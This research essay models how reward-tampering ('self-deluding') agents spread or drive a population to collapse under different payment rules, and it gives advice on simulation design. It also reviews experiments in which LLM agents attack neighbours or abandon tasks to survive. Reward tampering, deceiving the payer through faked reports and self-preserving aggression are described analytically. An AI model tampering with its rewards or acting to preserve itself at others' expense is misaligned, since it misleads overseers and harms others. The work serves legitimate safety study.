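Replicator dynamics only changes the shares of existing types, so a modeller has to add rediscovery of the box separately. Let *u* be the chance that a copy of a world-directed agent is self-deluding. For now, we assume that the reverse change never happens.

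With *c* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.2, a world-directed agent's fitness is 0.8, but only 0.8(1 − *u*) of its copies are world-directed. The population stops changing when this equals average fitness, which is 0.8 − 0.2*x*. Solving gives *x* = 4*u*, so a 1% rediscovery rate leaves about 4% of the population self-deluding. In general, the balance is

*x* = *u*/(1 − *w*<sub>D</sub>/*w*<sub>W</sub>).

At a rate of 25%, each world-directed agent produces 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 copies of its own type, the same number as each self-deluding agent. Above this rate, the world-directed type disappears despite its higher fitness.

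In *Quasispecies Made Simple*, Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005) analyse this kind of balance for viruses and other organisms that mutate often. They call the critical mutation rate an error threshold. The fitter type persists only while it produces more faithful copies of itself than the less fit type does. Its share falls gradually as the mutation rate approaches the threshold, even though what lies beyond is called an "error catastrophe". According to *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, the threshold depends only weakly on population size, but does depend on the assumed fitness values.

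It varies a great deal between payment rules here:

| Share paid by result (*c*) | Retained output (*e*) | Self-deluding share at 1% rediscovery | World-directed type disappears above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.3% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 38% | 2.7% |

World-directed agents are only slightly fitter in the last row (0.94 against 0.915), so a 1% rediscovery rate keeps more than a third of the population self-deluding. A designer facing guarding agents may gain more by making the box harder to find than by raising *c* slightly.

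Bull and colleagues show that there is no strict threshold if mutation can also restore the fitter type, however rarely. Suppose rediscovery is at 30%, above the 25% limit, but 1% of self-deluding agents' copies are world-directed because someone removes the box. With the original fitnesses, the world-directed type then settles at about 9% of the population instead of zero.

### When resources depend on real output

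These calculations track each type's share of the population, not the population's size, so they can show whether the world-directed type disappears but not whether the whole population dies out. The population dies out when even its most successful members fail to replace themselves, which can happen if the resources that agents share come from their own work.

Suppose the payer can distribute only what the agents produce, and divides this total in proportion to the incomes in the model. Each agent leaves an average of 1.25 copies per unit of average output, which is 1 − (1 − *e*)*x*. With *e* at 0.2, a population of world-directed agents could grow by 25% per generation, but growth stops once 25% of agents are self-deluding.

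Now let *c* be 0.2, below the 1/3 threshold, so that the ratio of self-deluding to world-directed agents grows by about 24% per generation. The population starts with 1,000 agents, the most that its world has room for, and 1% of them are self-deluding:

| Generation | Number of agents | Self-deluding share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 17 | 1,000 | 27% |
| 20 | 821 | 41% |
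| 25 | 174 | 67% |
| 30 | 5 | 85% |

The self-deluding type's share of the population rises throughout, but its numbers peak at about 335 in generation 20 and then fall because too few productive agents are left to support it. An observer who counted only agents would see no sign of a problem during the first 17 generations.

In *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017) prove a similar result for microbes in a well-mixed vessel with a constant supply of fresh nutrient. Cooperators make an enzyme that turns the nutrient into usable food. Cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme, so they grow faster. If any cheaters are present at the start, the ratio of cooperators to cheaters keeps falling until there is too little enzyme, and both types die out. Without cheaters, cooperators can survive indefinitely under suitable conditions if they start with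 a little enzyme or usable food.

Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, observed this collapse in the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, fed on gelatin that it has to digest with enzymes. Cultures with added cheaters collapsed, while cultures of only enzyme producers stayed dense. The theory predicted what happened to the population as a whole better than what happened to each type. The cheaters' share changed very differently across replicate cultures, which the researchers could explain only by adding new mutations to their model.

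The bacteria are a good match for passive agents, since cheaters contribute nothing to the food supply. Agents that still do some work need not cause a collapse. In the example, a population of only self-deluding agents can sustain itself if 1.25*e* is at least 1, so the retained output *e* must be at least 0.8. Guarding agents with a retained output of 0.9 could take over and keep the population at full size, with 10% less output. Their takeover would be harder to notice and would not end by itself.

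### Competition between populations

A population weakened by tampering may lose to another before it collapses. Suppose two populations, each with half of all agents, compete for the same limited room. Population A starts with 1% self-deluding agents, and population B has none. They do not exchange agents, and the remaining values are the same as in the shrinking population.

Self-deluding agents outcompete the other agents in A and make up 41% of it after 20 generations, but by then A has only 12% of all agents. After 25 generations, A has less than 1%. As a result, self-deluding agents' share of all agents peaks at about 7% in generation 17 and then falls.

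If A's self-deluding agents have a retained output of 0.9 instead, they make up 94% of A after 20 generations, and A still has 32% of all agents. A continues to shrink relative to B, but by only about 10% per generation.

B's success also depends on keeping self-deluding agents out. If one agent in 1,000 were self-deluding, such agents would make up a quarter of B within 28 generations, and B would then start to shrink too. Competition between populations can therefore protect world-directed agents only if new populations free of tampering appear often enough, or if tampering spreads slowly from one population to another.

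Biologists have studied the general form of this conflict. *Long-Time Behavior of a PDE Replicator Equation for Multilevel Selection* (2021) proves that cooperation persists when the strength of competition between groups, relative to competition within them, is above a threshold, and that defectors take over when it is below. *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas* (2019) traces the threshold to the tension between an individual's gain from defecting among cooperators and a group's gain from having many cooperators. *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups* (2022) finds that the threshold rises without bound as the advantage of groups of cooperators over groups of defectors tends to zero. Guarding agents are close to this case, since a population full of them produces almost as much as a world-directed one.

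A population's funders can also be deceived. Let *d* be the share of a population's funding that depends on its real output. The rest depends on its reported results. A fully self-deluding population then receives *de* + (1 − *d*) per agent, and a fully world-directed one receives *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*. These are the individual incomes with *d* in place of *c*, so the threshold is again 1/3 for *e* = 0.2. Tampering wins inside populations and loses between them only if *c* is below the threshold and *d* is above it. A company that rewards its agents by report might lose to competitors if its customers notice poor results, but it could prosper if its customers rely on the same reports.

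Braganza raises a related objection to economists who assume that market competition will remove firms with bad performance measures. He argues that this may hold for a single firm, but that it is unclear what would correct a whole society that competes by a faulty measure.

### Which assumptions change the winner

The final table starts from a baseline in which half of pay depends on results, retained output is 0.2, honest work scores 0.6, both types copy equally and nobody rediscovers the box. World-directed agents win in this baseline. Each row changes one assumption, except the last, which compares whole populations and assumes *c* is low enough for tampering to spread within them.

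Smaller changes can have the same effect when combined. Suppose retained output rises to 0.45 and the honest score falls to 0.4. World-directed agents stay ahead if only one of these changes is made, but self-deluding agents lead by 0.725 to 0.70 if both are.

| Assumption | Baseline | Type favoured by a higher value | Where the winner changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of each agent's pay that follows results (*c*) | 0.5 | World-directed | 1/3 |
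| Retained output (*e*) | 0.2 | Self-deluding | 0.6 |
| Score for honest work (*q*) | 0.6 | World-directed | 0.2 |
| Self-deluding copying share relative to rival's (*k*) | 1 | Self-deluding | 1.33 |
| Rediscovery rate per copy (*u*) | 0 | Self-deluding | 25% |
| Proportion of generations with payment by result, if the payer alternates | 0.5 | World-directed | 0.24 |
| Share of money in the result budget, if budgets are fixed | 0.5 | World-directed | Both types coexist from 0.45 down to 0.09; self-deluding agents win below that |
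| Share of a population's funding that follows real output (*d*) | 1 | World-directed populations | 1/3 |

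## Running the model as a simulation and checking it

The two-type model has an exact solution because each type always does the same amount of work and chance plays no part. A simulation can drop both restrictions, but it can also produce wrong results that look plausible, so it is safer to build it in two stages. The first stage keeps each type's behaviour fixed, so the modeller knows what the results should be. The second lets agents inherit their rewards and learn what to do.

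### A version with fixed behaviour

These steps use the costs from the earlier comparison of payment rules:

1. Create 1,000 agents of one type, each with between 50 and 100 units of energy. At each step, an agent uses 2 units to stay in operation, and full-time work uses 3 more.
2. Give every agent a tamper action that sets its reward to the maximum for one step, at a price of 0.25 units. World-directed agents have this action but never use it.
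3. Work out each agent's claim. A world-directed agent produces results worth 8 and reports 8. A self-deluding agent with a retained output of 0.25 produces 2 and reports 10. If *c* is the share of pay that follows results, the claim is *c* times the output plus 1 − *c* times the report.
4. Pay the claims from a fixed supply of 5,000 units per step. If they add up to more than that, reduce them all by the same proportion.
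5. Remove every agent that has run out of energy, and give each of the others a 0.1% chance of dying by accident.
6. Split any agent that reaches 100 units into a parent and a child of the same type, with half the energy each.
7. Once the number of agents has settled, pick ten at random and change them to the other type, leaving their energy as it was.
8. At fixed intervals, record each type's share, the number of agents and the total real output. Continue until one type has gone or the shares have stopped moving, then repeat with a new random seed (the number that determines a run's chance events).

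*Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection* (2026) uses a similar birth rule. Halving the parent's energy delays its next birth, which prevents population explosions. That simulation also has a safeguard against a complete population crash, which a study of extinction should leave out.

In this version, the type that can claim more per unit it spends wins. A world-directed agent claims 8 and spends 5, a ratio of 1.6. A self-deluding agent claims 10 − 8*c* and spends 3, so the two ratios are equal when *c* is 0.65. Accidents lower this threshold to about 0.64, because both types need a small surplus to replace their dead.

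The modeller needs all three records. Under payment by report, a world-directed population settles at about 990 agents with a total output of 7,900. After self-deluding agents have replaced them, the population is about 1,630 and total output is 3,300.

Before trying anything new, the modeller should check that the code reproduces some cases with known answers:

| Setting | Result the code must give |
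|---|---|
| All pay follows results | Self-deluding newcomers die out |
| The payer never sees the tampered signal | Self-deluding newcomers die out at every value of *c* |
| All pay follows reports | Self-deluding newcomers usually spread, and world-directed newcomers die out |
| Newcomers behave exactly like the other agents | Ten newcomers among 1,000 agents take over in about 1% of runs |
| No supply | World-directed agents are gone within 20 steps, self-deluding agents within 34 |
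| Supply is 70% of total output, and all agents are self-deluding | The population dies out |

Energy must also balance. At each step, the total energy that agents hold should change by what they receive, minus what they spend and what is lost when agents die. The published settings of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* fail this check. Food grows at 0.02 items per step, each worth 1 unit of energy, and an agent at rest uses 0.001 units per step, so the food could support at most 20 agents, but the population stayed at 130 to 150. Either the printed rate is wrong or the program works differently from the published description.

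### Newcomers and chance

A type that does well when it is common may do badly when it is rare, so the modeller has to introduce newcomers in both directions:

| Self-deluding newcomers spread | World-directed newcomers spread | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The self-deluding type wins |
| No | Yes | The world-directed type wins |
| Yes | Yes | The types coexist |
| No | No | Whichever type is common at the start stays common |

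Many newcomers with an advantage die out by chance. Suppose each newcomer leaves a Poisson-distributed number of successors, 1.05 on average. A single newcomer's line then dies out about 91% of the time, so five runs with one newcomer each would all fail to show the advantage 61% of the time. With ten newcomers, at least one line survives in about 63% of runs. Since ten newcomers with no advantage would take over in only about 1% of runs, 100 runs per setting are enough to tell the two cases apart.

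A small number of failed runs can't establish that the success rate is near zero. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the 95% confidence interval for 0 successes in 20 runs extends up to 17%.

### Letting agents inherit rewards and learn

The second version replaces fixed behaviour with learning. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* is a suitable template, with births and deaths that depend on energy and age. At each step, every agent observes the world and acts, and the program then updates each agent's energy and decides which agents reproduce or die. Agents update their policies every 1,024 steps. The modeller adds the tamper action and a reward of

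*r* = energy gained + *w* × *T*,

where *T* is 1 while a press of the tamper action is in effect and 0 otherwise. Each child inherits its parent's *w* with a small random change. An agent with a *w* of 0 gains nothing by tampering. It is still a reward learner, so it is world-directed only in this limited sense.

Four settings then vary one at a time, while the others stay at their normal values:

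| Setting | Values to try | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pay that follows results | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | Whether tampering reaches the payer matters as much as the share |
| Discount factor | 0.5, 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 | Short-sighted agents may forage badly even without a box |
| Food supply | Half, normal, double | Well-fed agents live longer, so a run covers fewer generations |
| Price per press | 0, 0.25, 1, 3 | Agents may respond to a price in reward but not to one in energy |

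This gives 13 settings. With newcomers in both directions and 100 runs each, the modeller needs 2,600 runs. One run of Kanagawa and Doya's simulation took 10 to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor, so the full set would take a single processor about three years. It is more practical to run everything in the fixed version and use the learning version only for settings close to where the winner changes. Some combinations of changes also need testing.

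Each setting needs two controls. In the first, the tamper action does nothing. In the second, births and deaths happen at random, so any trend comes from the copying process alone. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, show why the second control matters. They had 20 language-model agents answer arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts (their standing instructions). When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with a new agent whose prompt was a reworded copy of a successful agent's.

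Both markets paid 100 units for any answer. One fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other charged agents 1 unit for each token (a short piece of text) they produced, with no fine for wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. In a control that removed two agents at random each round, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise in the market that fined wrong answers. Some of that market's improvement may therefore have come from the way the model rewords prompts.

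The token market also shows why the first control matters. Its agents stopped doing useful work without any tamper action, because work used up tokens and brought in nothing. A modeller who saw output fall in a population with delusion boxes could easily blame the boxes when the actual cause was that work went unrewarded.

### Common errors

If reward determines which agents reproduce, self-deluding agents win under every payment rule, including payment by result. Births and deaths should therefore depend only on energy, age and accidents. To test this in the fixed version, the modeller can multiply every reward by ten and rerun the program with the same seed, which should leave every birth and death unchanged.

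A simulation that keeps population size fixed by replacing each dead agent at once can't show extinction. The warning sign is that the agents together spend more than they receive but their number never falls. In the final round of Pilgrim and colleagues' token market, the average agent received 100 units and spent 160. The population was living partly on the 1,000 units that came with each replacement. To correct this, the simulation should let the number of agents vary, give newborns energy only from their parents, and treat extinction as a possible outcome.

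Each press of the box should use energy and wear off, and accidents or rivals should be able to break the box. If the effect is permanent, agents press once and never need to press again, and changing the penalty for pressing has no effect. *Satisfied, Not Solving* subtracted the penalty from the reward the agent learned from, so a high penalty taught it to stop pressing. An energy penalty lowers the agent's fitness, but an agent with a large *w* may keep pressing until it starves. A reward penalty therefore tests learning, while an energy penalty also tests selection, and the modeller should run them separately.

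One error is to assume that deluded agents are passive. A sign of this is that retained output stays the same regardless of how dangerous the world is or how far ahead agents look. A small detail of the code can introduce the error. In Metoyer's grid worlds, pressing the reset used up the agent's turn, so tampering always took time away from the task. Letting agents work and tamper in the same step avoids this. Modellers can then measure retained output in the learning version, and should try values from 0 to 1 in the fixed version.

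Self-deluding agents may die out because they never learned to forage, which a modeller could mistake for selection against self-delusion. To check, the modeller can train agents one at a time, with births and deaths switched off, in a world small enough to calculate the best possible policy, and compare the agents with that policy. On one such grid, Metoyer found that the best policy stopped tampering once the penalty exceeded about 0.011 and reached the goal at every penalty. Most of his trained agents failed at a penalty of 0.01 because they hadn't learned the task. Giving newborns a competent starting policy would reduce this problem.

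It also helps to count presses per step. Metoyer classed an agent as a heavy tamperer if it pressed more than five times per episode, but an agent acting at random would press about 91 times in a 640-step episode. As he acknowledges, the label mostly reflected how long the episodes lasted.

A run is too short if shares are still rising or falling at the end, or if a run twice as long gives a different answer. Length should be measured in generations. In the smaller world of *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action*, where food was plentiful, agents lived an average of 120,668 steps, compared with 6,310 in the baseline. If the runs had the same number of steps, the smaller world probably went through far fewer generations, which may partly explain why rewards changed so little there.

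If mutation continues, each type's share of the population may never settle completely. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 users who copy more successful users' choices of AI assistant, and the population keeps fluctuating around a steady state. The modeller can start one run with mostly self-deluding agents and another with mostly world-directed agents. Once both runs fluctuate around the same level, the modeller can average the shares over a long period. If the runs never reach the same level, the starting population may determine the outcome.

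### Language-model agents that compete to survive

Language models could replace the simple learners in these simulations. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed language model agents in a world based on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation of agents competing for resources on a grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reproducing used 150. Agents could also share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but didn't tell agents to survive.

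In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents had 20 units each and there was no food. The share of trials with an attack depended on the model and on whether the prompt included the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game":

| Model | Attacks with the standard prompt | Attacks with the game sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% |
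| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude-Sonnet-4, Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% |

The figures above come from the paper's table, but its text reverses the Gemini-2.5-Flash result. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model and prompt. If so, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. Still, a single sentence may affect the results, which is a reason to repeat any such experiment with several wordings.

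In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. When the route led through lethal poison, GPT-4o's compliance fell from 100% to 33% of trials, while three other models still complied every time. Agents that give up a task to stay alive behave somewhat like guarding agents, but these agents had no box to guard. They could reproduce, up to a limit of 60 agents in the main experiments, but agents in the same run had no inherited differences for selection to act on.

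In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study how agents change their descriptions of themselves under pressure. They placed 25 agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, in a desert where each agent lost 1, 2 or 3 units of water per step. Each agent began with a written profile of its values and moral limits, and could revise a copy of that profile after gathering enough important memories. In the runs they report in detail, three agents survived to the end at the lowest rate of water loss, and none did at the two higher rates.

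Scarcity alone can't explain these deaths. The central water source restored about 37 units per step, and at the lowest loss the 25 agents together needed only 25 units. A test agent with perfect navigation survived all 300 steps. Most of the language-model agents in that condition probably died because they failed to reach the water in time, which is another case of poor performance that a modeller could mistake for selection.

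Nine agents revised their moral limits at the lowest water loss, compared with four at each of the higher levels. Ng and colleagues point out that dead agents can't revise anything, so this difference doesn't show that hardship makes agents hold on to their values. One character, Hale, revised its profile five times in one run but died before its first reflection in six others. Results from a population with delusion boxes would have the same bias. Agents that live longer have more time to discover the box, so tampering could appear to prolong life. The modeller should therefore compare agents of the same age and keep the last record of every agent that dies.

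Of the 111 moral limits that agents added across all nine runs, 27 were about self-deception, such as a promise not to "rationalize inaction as strategy". Ng and colleagues caution that such statements are not evidence of self-knowledge or lasting changes in values. Their agents could choose from eight actions, none of which let them tamper with a reward or reproduce.

Some other testbeds include inheritance. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents die when their energy or lifespan runs out, can steal from one another, and pass on personality traits with mutations. They also write themselves a short note to read at the next step, so they could mislead themselves, but they have no reward signal to fake. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), offspring inherit a mutated average of their parents' attributes, but one set of experiments makes survival easy so that agents compete mainly over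 reproduction. *OpenLife* (2026) has run six agents with limited budgets on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents earned some outside income, but six are too few to study selection.

The closest candidates each lack something:

| Testbed | Can agents die? | What do new agents inherit? | Is there a tamper action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Yes | No traits that vary | No |
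| Ng and colleagues | Yes | There are no new agents | No |
| *TerraLingua* | Yes | Mutated personality traits | No |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Yes, through bankruptcy | A mutated system prompt | No |
| *Satisfied, Not Solving* | No | There are no new agents | Yes |

Pilgrim and colleagues' market would probably need the fewest changes. Its agents receive no feedback that they could fake, so a modeller could show each agent a running score and provide a tool that overwrites it, then pay agents either for correct answers or for the score they display. The modeller would also have to let the number of agents vary.

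Selection in such a market could act only on differences between prompts, so it couldn't remove a tendency to tamper that came from the underlying model.
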